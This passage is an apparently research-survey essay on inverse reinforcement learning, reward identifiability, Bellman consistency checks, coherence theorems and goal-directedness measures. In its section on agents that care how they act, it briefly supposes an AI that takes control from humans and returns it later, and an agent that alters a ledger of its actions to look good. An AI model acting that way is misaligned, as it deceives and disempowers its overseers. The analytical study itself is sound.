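Conventions are still useful for comparing rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a canonical representative, a standard member that stands for the whole family. One way to compute it is to fix any policy π and replace the reward R with

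E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)],

where V^π is the value of π under R. Take π to be "go, go" in the three-state example. Both the original reward of 8 and its shaped version turn into −2 for staying in A, −6 for going back from B and 0 for the two "go" actions. Shaping and redistribution therefore no longer count as differences.

Skalse and Abate then rescale the representatives to a common size and measure the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small distance also guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses only a small fraction of the range of possible returns. These guarantees hold for the dynamics and discount factor used in the calculation.

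### When one agent is enough

A state-only reward is a substantive assumption that observations can contradict. Suppose two corridors lead from A to B and take equally long. If the reward depends only on the state, an agent following the exponential rule must use both equally often, so a persistent preference for one rules out every state-only reward.

Even when one state-only reward fits the behaviour, others may fit too. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value. In a deterministic world, we can check this by linking every two states that can both follow the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states, directly or through other states. The three-state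 world meets this condition because A and B can both follow A, and A and G can both follow B.

Behaviour cannot fully determine the reward in a world that alternates between day and night whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 2 from the reward of every night state changes no decision, because the discounted sum of these changes is the same on every path from a given state. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 + … = 0 from any day state and −2 from any night state.

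Justin Fu and colleagues tried to recover such rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. Their method trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from a learner's. Its score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the true reward and h is meant to absorb any shaping. According to Kang's analysis, even a perfectly trained classifier recovers only the log-probability of the expert's moves, log π(a | s), which can already be estimated from the expert's choice frequencies. Splitting this log-probability into a reward and a potential requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, enough links between states and exact convergence. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

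A known deadline can help recover a reward even without assuming that the reward depends only on the state. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future rewards to consider, so changes in its behaviour help to separate immediate rewards from later ones. On the last step, if nothing follows, its choices depend only on immediate rewards. In B, the agent would then choose "go" with a probability of 67%, 63% or 50% under the three rewards in the table.

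Cao and colleagues prove that observing such an agent identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the final payoff is known, and the agent's possible paths are varied enough. In a deterministic world where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough. In the three-state world, an agent starting in A needs three steps.

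### Several experts with the same reward

Another source of evidence is a second expert who has the same reward but faces different dynamics or discounts the future differently. Each expert's policy determines the reward once we know that expert's values, v₁ or v₂. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree in every state and for every action:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

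We know the policies, so the unknowns are the two sets of values. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues showed that sufficiently different experts identify the reward up to a constant, but they stated the condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland and colleagues gave a condition that can be calculated. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the unknowns' coefficients has rank 2n − 1. The rank cannot reach 2n because no behaviour can reveal the constant in an endless process.

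Observing a second agent that differs only in its discount factor can be enough to identify the reward. The condition is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert, and the three-state world meets it. A second agent that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) would choose as the first agent does on the last step before a deadline, with a 67%, 63% or 50% chance of "go" in B, depending on the reward.

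Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. On a grid of 100 cells where moves sometimes went astray, they also recovered the reward up to a constant from experts who differed in noise level or discount factor. These experts followed the assumed model exactly, so the tests support the algebra but don't show how well the method works on people.

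Observing more experts won't identify the reward if part of the world changes independently of everything the agents do. Each agent may receive an extra reward on sunny days, for example, but since its actions don't affect the weather, that reward never influences its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot then be identified even up to a constant. This covers many economic models, in which demand or market prices change regardless of what the agents do.

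Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features may solve the problem, because it reduces the number of unknowns. Rolland and colleagues applied this to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently. The model has 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799, but two experts gave only 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital and its new investment. The enlarged system reached its full rank of 803, enough to recover the weights exactly, without the usual unknown constant. The result depends on having the right features, which the researchers knew because they had built the model.

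Researchers also have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank, to exceed the estimation error times √(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5 times the error.

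### When the remaining ambiguity matters

If researchers use a learned reward in the environment where they learned it, the ambiguity may be harmless. Skalse and Abate show that with enough data from an agent following the exponential rule, any reward that fits will rank all policies in the same order as the true one. Data from a perfectly optimal agent give a weaker guarantee. Any reward that fits will have the same optimal policies as the true one, but it may rank the other policies wrongly, except in trivial cases. Their ranking matters because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

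The guarantee can fail completely when the dynamics change. Suppose that attempts to leave A succeed half the time and have a true reward of 0. A reward of 500 for success and −500 for failure also averages 0, so both rewards fit the same behaviour. If the chance of success rises to 60%, the second reward averages 100 per attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, however slightly, you can choose any average and find a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has that average under the new dynamics.

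This problem disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state, but potential shaping can still cause others, as with the three predictions of 38%, 44% and 50%. Changing the discount factor can cause even worse ones. With γ = 0.5, the shaped reward from the earlier table (3 for staying in A, 9 for leaving, −9 for going back from B and 2 for going on) leads to the right plan, "go, go". With γ = 0.9, staying in A forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 under that reward, while going to G is worth only 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8. The true reward is 8 for entering G, so the best plan is still to go there.

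These theorems are about the worst reward that fits the data. A learning method that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose rewards of 500 and −500, and what it learns might transfer well. But that success would be due to the preference, so it would depend on whether the true reward is also small or simple.

A learned reward can sometimes transfer to a new environment without being the true reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two experts will work in a third environment exactly when observing an expert there would add no further information about the reward. In their 400-state grid example, wind pushes the agent around and changes independently of it, so the reward is not identifiable. But after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information about the reward, and a reward learned from the four produced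 the correct policy for a new pattern. The investment model also met the condition for a third environment, so the firm's behaviour there was predictable although its reward remained ambiguous.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into choices. If the observer gets the temperature wrong, the learned reward is too large or too small by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. But Skalse and Abate find that if the observer gets the discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong, the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to have the right optimal policies.

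This is a particular concern for research on people, who seem to discount the future differently from the standard model. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study agents that may, for example, give a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting that matches human choices better in many experiments. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After buying, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, and so doesn't exercise.

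When a person's preferences change over time, it is no longer obvious which policy is best for them. Skalse and Abate formalise several versions of such an agent and conclude that its behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data and the right model of its discounting. Under standard exponential discounting, all the rewards that fit the behaviour at least have the same optimal policies in the original environment.

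### How quickly estimates improve with data

Finite data adds sampling error to the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how fast this error shrinks when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and each task has a fixed number of steps. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations.

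If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model, the expected squared error approaches βd/n, where β is the strength of the entropy bonus. With ten features, β = 1 and 1,000 demonstrations, that is 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can do much better. For any estimator, there are true weights for which the squared error is at least a constant times βd/n with a probability of one half or more, even if the learner already knows roughly what the weights are.

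The mismatch between the expert's behaviour and the learner's also falls at the rate 1/n, down to whatever level the chosen features allow. Earlier guarantees for this kind of loss fell only as 1/√n, so making the bound 100 times smaller took 10,000 times as many demonstrations, rather than 100 times as many. With random dynamics, the upper and lower bounds may not match, and it is unknown whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy.

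The error measure gives more importance to directions of change in the weights that affect behaviour more strongly, and none to directions that leave it unchanged. The theorem on the weights assumes that the choice of features has removed all directions of the latter kind. The rate of 1/n therefore applies only after other assumptions have removed the ambiguity due to potential shaping. A million more demonstrations from the agent that chooses at random in A and B would give a more precise estimate of its choice probabilities, but would not help to decide between the three rewards that explain them.

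## Which restrictions on the reward turn consistency into a real test?

A consistency check can fail only if we rule out some rewards beforehand. The remaining rewards form a reward class, and a candidate passes if at least one reward in the class makes it exactly right. Every candidate passes if the class contains every reward, while a class with a single reward gives the ordinary Bellman check. In a 2024 exchange, AI safety researchers came up with a useful class between these extremes, in which rewards arrive only at the end of a task.

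Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto proposed a way to measure how coherent a policy is in small MDPs. John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind the toy coherence theorem, suggested checking more directly whether the values satisfy the Bellman equation with no immediate payoff. Xu, Ngo and Soto answered that if no reward is specified, some value function always fits both the policy and the Bellman equation. Wentworth replied that this is true only if the equation allows a payoff at every step.

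### Removing the payoff at every step

With no payoffs along the way, no discount and no chance events, the Bellman optimality equation becomes

V(s) = max V(s′), over the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step.

A state is then worth as much as the best state it leads to. Wentworth's example is an agent that moves from A to B when it could stay in A, and from B to A when it could stay in B. Unless the agent is indifferent, the first choice implies that B is worth more than A and the second implies the opposite, so no value function fits both. If each step could have its own payoff, a reward for moving would explain both choices.

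The check has to exclude value functions that give every state the same score, because they fit any policy. The reward also has to be nonzero somewhere, because in an endless process with γ below 1, a reward of zero everywhere has only one consistent value function, which is zero everywhere. The equation is therefore useful inside a region without rewards when the agent gets its reward on leaving the region or when time runs out.

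One of the proposal's authors then worked out that a coherent policy in such a region should take the shortest path to whichever exit it chooses and trade exit value off against distance at a fixed rate. With γ = 0.5 and exits worth 8 and 2, the agent should prefer the exit worth 8 unless the other is more than two steps closer. If an agent accepts a three-step detour to one exit from some states but refuses a one-step detour to the same exit from others, no pair of exit values can explain both choices.

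### The value cache

Wentworth explained the idea with a cache, a table where a program stores results it will need again. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so a cache of Fibonacci numbers that contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row must have an error. We can tell this from those three entries alone.

His next example is a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number scores points. The cache stores the best final score the player can still reach from each number on each turn. From 23, the permitted moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the entry for 23 on turn 5 must equal the largest of those four numbers' entries on turn 6. Suppose these are 30, 35, 20 and 38, but the entry for 23 is 50 instead of 38. The cache must be wrong, and we can tell without knowing how many points each final number is worth. This is because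 the scoring rule directly sets only the entries for the end of the game, and every earlier entry must equal the largest entry the player can move to on the next turn.

Now suppose the player can also earn points along the way. Let u(s, t) be the points for holding number s on turn t. The equation and its rearrangement are

V(s, t) = u(s, t) + max V(s′, t + 1), so u(s, t) = V(s, t) − max V(s′, t + 1).

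A bonus of 12 for holding 23 on turn 5 makes the entry of 50 correct. The same subtraction gives a bonus for every other entry, so any table is correct for some short-term utility u. This utility is the reverse-engineered reward again, except that it can vary from turn to turn. If we require u to be zero before the end, the subtraction has to give zero everywhere, and most tables fail.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* compares this to electric fields. Some arrangement of charges can produce any field, so we can't rule out any field if charges could be anywhere. In a region known to be empty, the field has to obey much stricter equations, which we can check without knowing the positions of the charges outside it.

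### A policy that no final outcome can explain

The theorem applies this idea to policies. It assumes that each action has one certain result, that the agent sees the whole state, and that only the state at a final time T has any value. Under these assumptions, some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good.

Suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms in one step but always stays where it is. When it starts in the first room, it could move to the second or third but stays, so the first must be at least as good as the others. The same reasoning applies to the other two rooms. All three must therefore be equally good, so nothing the agent does matters.

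The general proof has five steps:

1. Let u(z) be the value of final state z. Working backwards from the end, each earlier state is worth as much as the best state reachable from it. A policy is optimal exactly when every move leads to a reachable state with the highest value.
2. Suppose that two states both allow a move to P or to Q at the same time, and that the policy chooses P from one and Q from the other. If the policy is optimal, P is worth at least as much as Q and Q at least as much as P, so they have the same value.
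3. Let p be the final state that the agent reaches from P, and q the one it reaches from Q. An optimal policy obtains the full value of each state it passes through, so P is worth u(p) and Q is worth u(q). Hence u(p) = u(q).
4. Such equalities form chains. More generally, every choice implies that the final state the agent reaches is at least as good as any other it could have reached. If these comparisons form a loop, all the final states in the loop have the same value. When loops connect all the final states, u must be uniform.
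5. If they don't, sort the final states into groups whose members must be equal. Comparisons between groups can't form a loop, because a loop would have merged them. We can therefore rank the groups so that no choice goes against the ranking, and use each group's rank as its value. The policy is optimal for these values, and they are not all equal.

So a policy fails exactly when its contradictions link all the final states. A policy with only a few contradictions still passes, but fewer values are possible. The proof also uses the agent's choices from many starting points. Someone who watched a single run of the always-stay agent would see it stay in the first room and could reasonably conclude that it prefers that room.

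Wentworth and Lorell consider chance events easy to add, but not uncertainty about the current state. An agent that can't see the whole state may act differently on two visits to the same state without being inconsistent, because it has different information each time. It may also change the world to store information for later. They write that this uncertainty destroys the proof, because a value function over states no longer makes sense.

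Small mistakes cause less trouble. If a policy always comes within ε of the best possible result, contradictory choices between two outcomes imply that their values differ by at most ε. These margins add up along a chain, so two outcomes linked by ten contradictions could differ by up to 10ε. The conclusion could therefore be weak for a somewhat error-prone agent in a large world.

### Applying the restriction to A, B and G

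Suppose we know that only entering G has a reward in the three-state world, but not how large it is. Call the amount x, with x at least 0. With γ = 0.5 and G worth 0, the equations are

V(A) = max( 0.5 V(A), 0.5 V(B) ) and V(B) = max( 0.5 V(A), x ).

Staying in A forever earns nothing, so A is worth half as much as B. Going back from B to A is then worth only a quarter of V(B), so B gets its value from the move into G, and V(B) = x. The only functions that pass are (x/2, x, 0).

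The candidate V̂ = (10, 2, 0) fails for every x. Its Bellman error at A is still 5, because the unknown reward doesn't appear in the equation for A. At B its value is 2, but going back gives 5, so the error there is at least 3.

The restriction also makes "go, go" the only optimal policy among the four deterministic ones if x is positive. The agent that goes from A to B and back, Wentworth's example of incoherence, never collects any reward.

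Passing the check doesn't determine x. Both (4, 8, 0) and (8, 16, 0) pass, but if the true reward is 8, the second function gives double the correct values. Failing can mean that the values are wrong or that the true reward lies outside the class. For example, (10, 2, 0) fails even though its values are exactly right for the shaped reward in the earlier section.

### How much other restrictions leave to test

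We can compare reward classes by counting the equations a candidate must satisfy. In the three-state world with G fixed at 0, V̂ contains two numbers and Q̂ contains four.

| Allowed rewards | Equations on V̂ | Equations on Q̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward for each action | 0 | 0 |
| Any reward that depends only on the current state | 0 | 2 |
| An unknown x ≥ 0 for entering G, otherwise 0 | 1 | 3 |
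| 8 for entering G, otherwise 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each free number in the reward can absorb one equation. State-only rewards have one free number per state, which is enough to make any V̂ correct:

r(s) = V̂(s) − γ max_a E[V̂(s′)].

The reward implied by Q̂, which is Q̂(s, a) − γE[max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′)], has to be the same for all actions in a state. With n states and k actions in each, this gives n(k − 1) equations. Of the three Q-functions in the earlier table, only Q̂₂ satisfies them. The true Q* fails because its implied rewards in B are 0 for going back and 8 for going on. A restriction that excludes the true reward will reject the correct values, however many equations it provides.

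Some policies are also inconsistent with every state-only reward. For agents that follow the exponential rule, Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the policy exactly when a certain system of linear equations has a solution. With n states and k actions, comparing the actions within each state gives n(k − 1) equations. The unknowns are the n state values, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves the equations unchanged, so at most n − 1 are independent. That leaves at least n(k − 2) + 1 conditions for the policy to satisfy, or at least 21 with 10 states and 4 actions. The three-state world has two equations and two independent unknowns, so every policy that gives each action a positive probability fits some state-only reward.

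Requiring the same reward to explain values in several environments adds equations too, much as observing several experts helped to identify a reward.

A limit on the size of rewards is less useful. For V̂ to be optimal under some reward between −R and R, the gap V̂(s) − γ max_a E[V̂(s′)] must lie between −R and R in every state. The gaps at A and B are 5 and −3 for the odd candidate (10, 2, 0), and 0 and 6 for the true values (4, 8, 0). With a limit of R = 5, the odd candidate therefore passes and the true values fail. Allowing rewards only for entering G works because it fixes where the reward can arise, which a limit on size does not.

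This also explains a result in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). Xu and Rivera trained a table of Q-values on Taxi, a simulated task in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The reward is 20 for delivering the passenger, −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off, and −1 for every other action. They measured the average size of Q(s, a) − γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), which should be zero if there is no immediate reward. It increased during training, and they concluded that zero reward is a very strong assumption.

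For a Q-table, however, that quantity is the reverse-engineered reward itself. A table initialized to zero starts with a gap of zero, while an exact table has a gap equal to the size of the true reward for each action. Since two of the six actions are illegal in most states, the average for an exact table is about 4. Successful learning should produce this increase in a task with a reward at every step, so the increase isn't evidence against long-range planning.

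Some reward classes allow a test even when the transitions are unknown. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) considers agents that try to reach a given goal with the smallest total penalty. For a single goal, the optimal values can be any function of the state. For all goals together, the optimal penalties must satisfy the triangle inequality, because the agent can always travel through an intermediate point. If an evaluator estimates 3 minutes from home to the station, 4 from the station to the office, and 10 from home to the office, at least one estimate is wrong. The penalties need not be symmetric, since the way back may be uphill and take longer. The paper proves that these conditions are complete, meaning that any set of penalties that satisfies them is optimal in some MDP.

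*Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (2024) extends the inequality to some shaped rewards, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. The inequality can't hold for every potential, since an arbitrary potential can turn the values for each goal into any function.

### Weighting rewards by simplicity

Researchers can also treat complicated rewards as less plausible instead of excluding them. Xu, Ngo and Soto took this approach in their original proposal, and Xu and Rivera developed it further. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks an action at random in each state. The other draws a random reward function and computes an optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

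G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions).

Some policies get a higher ratio because they are optimal for far more reward functions than others are. A variant favours simple reward functions by giving random rewards to only a few transitions and zero to the rest.

A small version shows how this works. Suppose exactly one of the four moves in A and B has a reward of 1, and each move is equally likely to be the one. If it is staying in A, the best policy is "stay, back". If it is either of the two moves between A and B, the best policy is "go, back", which earns the reward on every round trip. If it is entering G, the best policy is "go, go". The policy "stay, go" is never best. Random choice would produce each policy a quarter of the time, so the ratios are:

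| Policy | Chance under a random sparse reward | Ratio G |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, back | 1/4 | 1 |
| Go, back | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go, go | 1/4 | 1 |
| Stay, go | 0 | 0 |

The agent that walks back and forth gets the highest rating here but fails Wentworth's check. The two approaches measure different things because sparse rewards can still be collected repeatedly along the way, whereas the zero-payoff equation rules that out inside its region.

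Larger problems have too many policies to count. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10, or about a million. Xu and Rivera instead mix equal numbers of policies from the two sources and train a classifier to tell which source each one came from. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from a random reward, Bayes' rule gives G = p/(1 − p). For example, a policy with p = 0.8 has G = 4.

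They tested this on about 10,000 random MDPs of that size, with γ = 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had an action that left the state unchanged. For half of the MDPs, they got the policy by solving for a sparse random reward, and for the other half they used a random policy. The classifiers' inputs were features of the policy and the environment, but not the reward.

The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stayed put, followed by the number of other states directly reachable from the states it visited, and then the distance to the loop in which it ended up. Policies from random rewards stayed put less often and visited states from which they could reach more other states directly. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features.

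A random policy chooses to stay in at least a quarter of states on average, whereas an optimal policy can usually do better by moving. This explains part of the result, because the classifier can use that difference without detecting anything like planning. The same features also failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the comparison most relevant to simplicity.

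The result also depended on the environment. When Xu and Rivera used random transitions without the guaranteed option to stay, 10,000 random rewards led to almost as many different optimal policies, and making the rewards sparser didn't change this. In such an environment, the ratio is close to 1 for most policies, so the measure gives little information about any of them.

A later test on Taxi showed the weakness more clearly. The researchers trained 50 Q-tables on dense random rewards and 50 on rewards in only 1% of the states, and their classifiers learned to tell the resulting policies apart. They then took policies trained on the normal task and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. They also swapped each action with its partner, so that north became south and east became west, and the ratings still didn't change.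 Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stayed in place.

They made a similar comparison with the language model Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning some copies on one random token per example and others on every token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart on a new dataset. The sparsity of a training signal therefore leaves a detectable trace, but nobody had established that the sparsely trained copies were more goal-directed.

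Other measures define simplicity by the length of a description. Xu and Rivera discuss one by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher. For each possible utility function, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy and subtracts the length needed to specify the utility. It then selects the utility with the largest difference. A utility that rewards a system for whatever it does, as in Shah's argument, takes about as long to specify as the system's own rule, so the difference is close to zero. The difference can be larger for a chess program, because the rules for winning are shorter than a program that wins. Kosoy's measure gives a principled way to avoid objectives made to fit the behavior, but it can't be computed exactly, and the lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions.

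*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts with a stated utility function instead. For each level of utility a policy could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level, then measures how well the best of these policies predicts the agent's actual choices. If a mouse reliably heads for cheese, a utility function that values cheese predicts its moves much better than chance. The measure also gives a high score to a mouse that reliably avoids cheese, so a high score means that the utility is relevant to the behaviour, but not necessarily that the agent is pursuing it.

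### Who chooses the reward class?

A critic in the discussion of *A simple toy coherence theorem* argued that restricting utility to distant outcomes doesn't remove the free choice, because we could take any system, look at its effects on some faraway region and define a utility that ranks those effects highest. In the critic's view, a system is an optimiser only relative to a chosen set of properties, and how frightening an AI system is depends on how close those properties are to the ones people naturally think in. The critic expected some overlap but didn't find that frightening in itself.

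Wentworth said he had once defended the restriction by pointing to resources such as money. He had argued that designers can measure how efficiently a system uses these resources, so they will train systems to use them well. He now thinks the theorem needs only a notion of distance in space and time, not a list of valuable resources.

The proof supports him on that point. The always-stay policy fails whatever the final values are. The critic's construction explains a single course of events, whereas the theorem compares choices from many starting points. But someone still has to decide when two courses of events end in the same state, and a notion of distance doesn't settle that. Without that decision, there may be no contradictory choices to find.

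The critic doubted that passing the test tells us much about how hard a system will pursue any particular thing. A system may have preferences about a resource and make long-term plans without trying to get as much of it as possible. The theorem shows only that some final values fit the policy, and those values could level off once the system has a modest amount of the resource.

### Agents that also care how they act

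Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that agents can care about the future and other things at the same time. Yudkowsky's pizza-swapping diner looks irrational if he cares only about which pizza he gets. Byrnes imagines a customer who pays for the swaps because he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. The same behaviour satisfies this customer's preferences perfectly.

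Byrnes's more serious example is an AI that scores each plan on two questions: whether there will eventually be many paperclips, and whether humans will remain in control. The second question is about the whole course of the plan, not just the final state. An AI that cared only about humans being in control at the end could take control away from them and return it much later. Byrnes's AI would reject that plan, but it could still invent things and plan far ahead.

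Such an agent can fail the zero-payoff check even though its values are correct. Suppose entering G gives a reward of 8, but the agent dislikes going from A to B, so that step has a reward of −1. The best plan is still "go, go", and the correct values are (3, 8, 0). Without the −1, leaving A would be worth 4, so the zero-payoff equation is off by −1 at A, which is exactly the reward it leaves out. A small error can therefore mean that an agent mostly pursues distant outcomes but gives some weight to how it gets there, which a pass-or-fail result would hide.

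Byrnes still expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and he criticises proposals that assume otherwise. He also accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will produce more of them than one that also cares about human control. He argues that an AI that fails the test cannot care only about the distant future, though it may still care about it strongly.

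### When a richer description of the state makes the test vacuous

In the example of the building with two entrances, contradictory choices can disappear once a state records the route. Byrnes stated the general condition in the discussion of the toy theorem. If the agent always starts in the same place and paths never rejoin after they split, only one path leads to each final state, so whatever the agent does is the best way to reach the state it ends up in. Wentworth agreed that the theorem doesn't apply in this case.

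The physical world may be like this at the smallest scale, because the exact positions of molecules preserve traces of everything that has happened. Byrnes gives the example of a preference never to use one's little finger, which someone with perfect knowledge of the present and unlimited computing power could restate as an extremely long condition on air molecules on 1 January 2050. He considers this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, the same outcome can be reached in many ways. Wentworth adds that the theorem requires an agent that sees the whole state, and no real agent sees every molecule.

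A written record of the past is a harder case. Suppose an agent wants a ledger of its actions to look good in 2050. If it can alter the ledger, it can do as it likes for 25 years and then change the entries, so its preference is about the final state. If nobody can alter the ledger, the agent has to behave well throughout. Byrnes would call the second case a preference about history, implemented through the ledger. The preference has the same formal description in both cases, and only the available actions differ.

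When the state records the full history and only final states have a reward, every deterministic policy passes the test, but a value function can still fail it. Suppose an agent makes three choices, each between two actions. There are 15 possible states, including the start, and 8 of them are final. Every deterministic policy is optimal for some choice of rewards on those 8 states. But a value function must give each of the other 7 states the higher of its two successors' values, so its 15 values must satisfy 7 equations. Text written token by token has the same tree structure. If only complete texts have a reward, every deterministic policy for writing them passes the test, but the values assigned to unfinished texts can fail it.

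This works only if the scores keep a fixed meaning. Suppose someone claims that the scores cover only rewards still to come, and that the history also records rewards the agent has already earned. The total for a state is then its score plus its past earnings. If a state has a score of 50 and its better successor has 38, the two totals agree if we assume the agent earned 12 on the way. Choosing past earnings this way satisfies all 7 equations for any scores. Since past earnings are now a function of the state, adding them to the scores is potential shaping again.

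## What have consistency checks on trained evaluators shown?

Researchers have run consistency checks on several kinds of trained evaluators, which are models that score states, positions or partial answers. The checks differ mainly in how much of the reward was known. In simulated robot tasks, the reward was known at every step. In chess, the only reward is the result of the game. For language models, researchers usually had to fit part of the reward. The check is strongest when the reward is known, but even then an evaluator can have a small Bellman error and a large value error.

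### How large can the value error be?

Suppose that, ignoring signs, the largest Bellman error of V̂ in any state is ε and the largest value error is D. In terms of the Bellman update T from the uniqueness proof, the Bellman error is V̂ − TV̂, and the true values satisfy V* = TV*. In every state,

V̂ − V* = (V̂ − TV̂) + (TV̂ − TV*).

The first bracket is at most ε. The second is at most γD, because the update shrinks the gap between any two value functions by at least a factor of γ. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

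D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The same identity also gives a lower limit on D, the largest value error. The Bellman error can't exceed D + γD, so D is at least ε/(1 + γ). The odd candidate (10, 2, 0) has Bellman errors of 5 and −6 when γ is 0.5, so its largest value error must lie between 4 and 12, and it is 6.

With γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 1 allows a value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Fujimoto and colleagues prove the same two limits for a fixed policy and show that value functions can reach either one.

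The range is wide because errors can cancel. For a fixed policy, subtracting the equation for the true values from the candidate's gives

Bellman error now = value error now − γ × expected value error at the next step.

With a discount factor of 0.99, if every score is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. If each score is instead wrong by only 1, with random signs, the errors at successive steps don't reliably cancel, and the average size of the Bellman error is again 1. The two value functions look equally good by this measure, although the first is a hundred times further from the truth.

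The scores that are 100 too high everywhere are exactly right for a reward that is 1 higher at every step, since with a discount factor of 0.99 an extra 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They also rank all actions correctly, because the excess is the same everywhere. The scores with random errors of 1 could reverse a close decision. A large value error may therefore not affect an agent's choices, though it would mislead someone who compared the score with an outside figure, such as the cost of running the task.

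### Low Bellman errors and inaccurate values

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice on five simulated robots. The simulator fixed the reward, and its physics were deterministic, so they could calculate Bellman errors exactly. For each robot, they chose an expert control policy, estimated its true values by running it, and compared methods for learning those values from recorded data.

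One method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the scores to minimise the squared Bellman error. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, moves each score towards the reward plus the discounted score of the next step, but holds the next step's score fixed during each update. If a low Bellman error were a good sign of accuracy, Bellman residual minimisation should have produced more accurate scores.

The table gives some of the results, with value errors shown as fractions of the average true value. At a noise level of 0.5, the recorded robot took a completely random action half the time. Otherwise it took the expert's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the action's full range.

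| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, expert's own moves | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah, expert's own moves | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

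On the noisy Humanoid data, residual minimisation had a squared Bellman error almost 7,000 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation, but a value error six times higher. Fitted Q-evaluation gave more accurate values on every noisy dataset. When the data came from the expert's own moves and all the value functions came from the same training method, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error. It could therefore help to track one method's progress, even though it couldn't rank different methods.

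Noisy data cause trouble because they leave out steps the policy would take. Suppose we want the values of the policy "go, go" in the three-state world, but the data contain only the move from A to B, with its reward of 0. Scores of 10 for A and 20 for B satisfy the Bellman equation on that move, since 10 = 0.5 × 20, but the true values are 4 and 8. The scores imply a reward of 20 for entering G, which no recorded move contradicts. A missing transition therefore weakens the check in the same way as an unspecified reward.

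Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the policy may reach a state and action missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions have a Bellman error of zero on every recorded step. In the robot experiments, added noise made the recorded actions differ from the expert's, so the data generally lacked the action the expert would take next. Residual minimisation can change the score of that missing action until the Bellman equation holds. Fitted Q-evaluation can't do this directly, but it depends on the network generalising well to actions it has not seen.

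### Chess evaluations before and after a move

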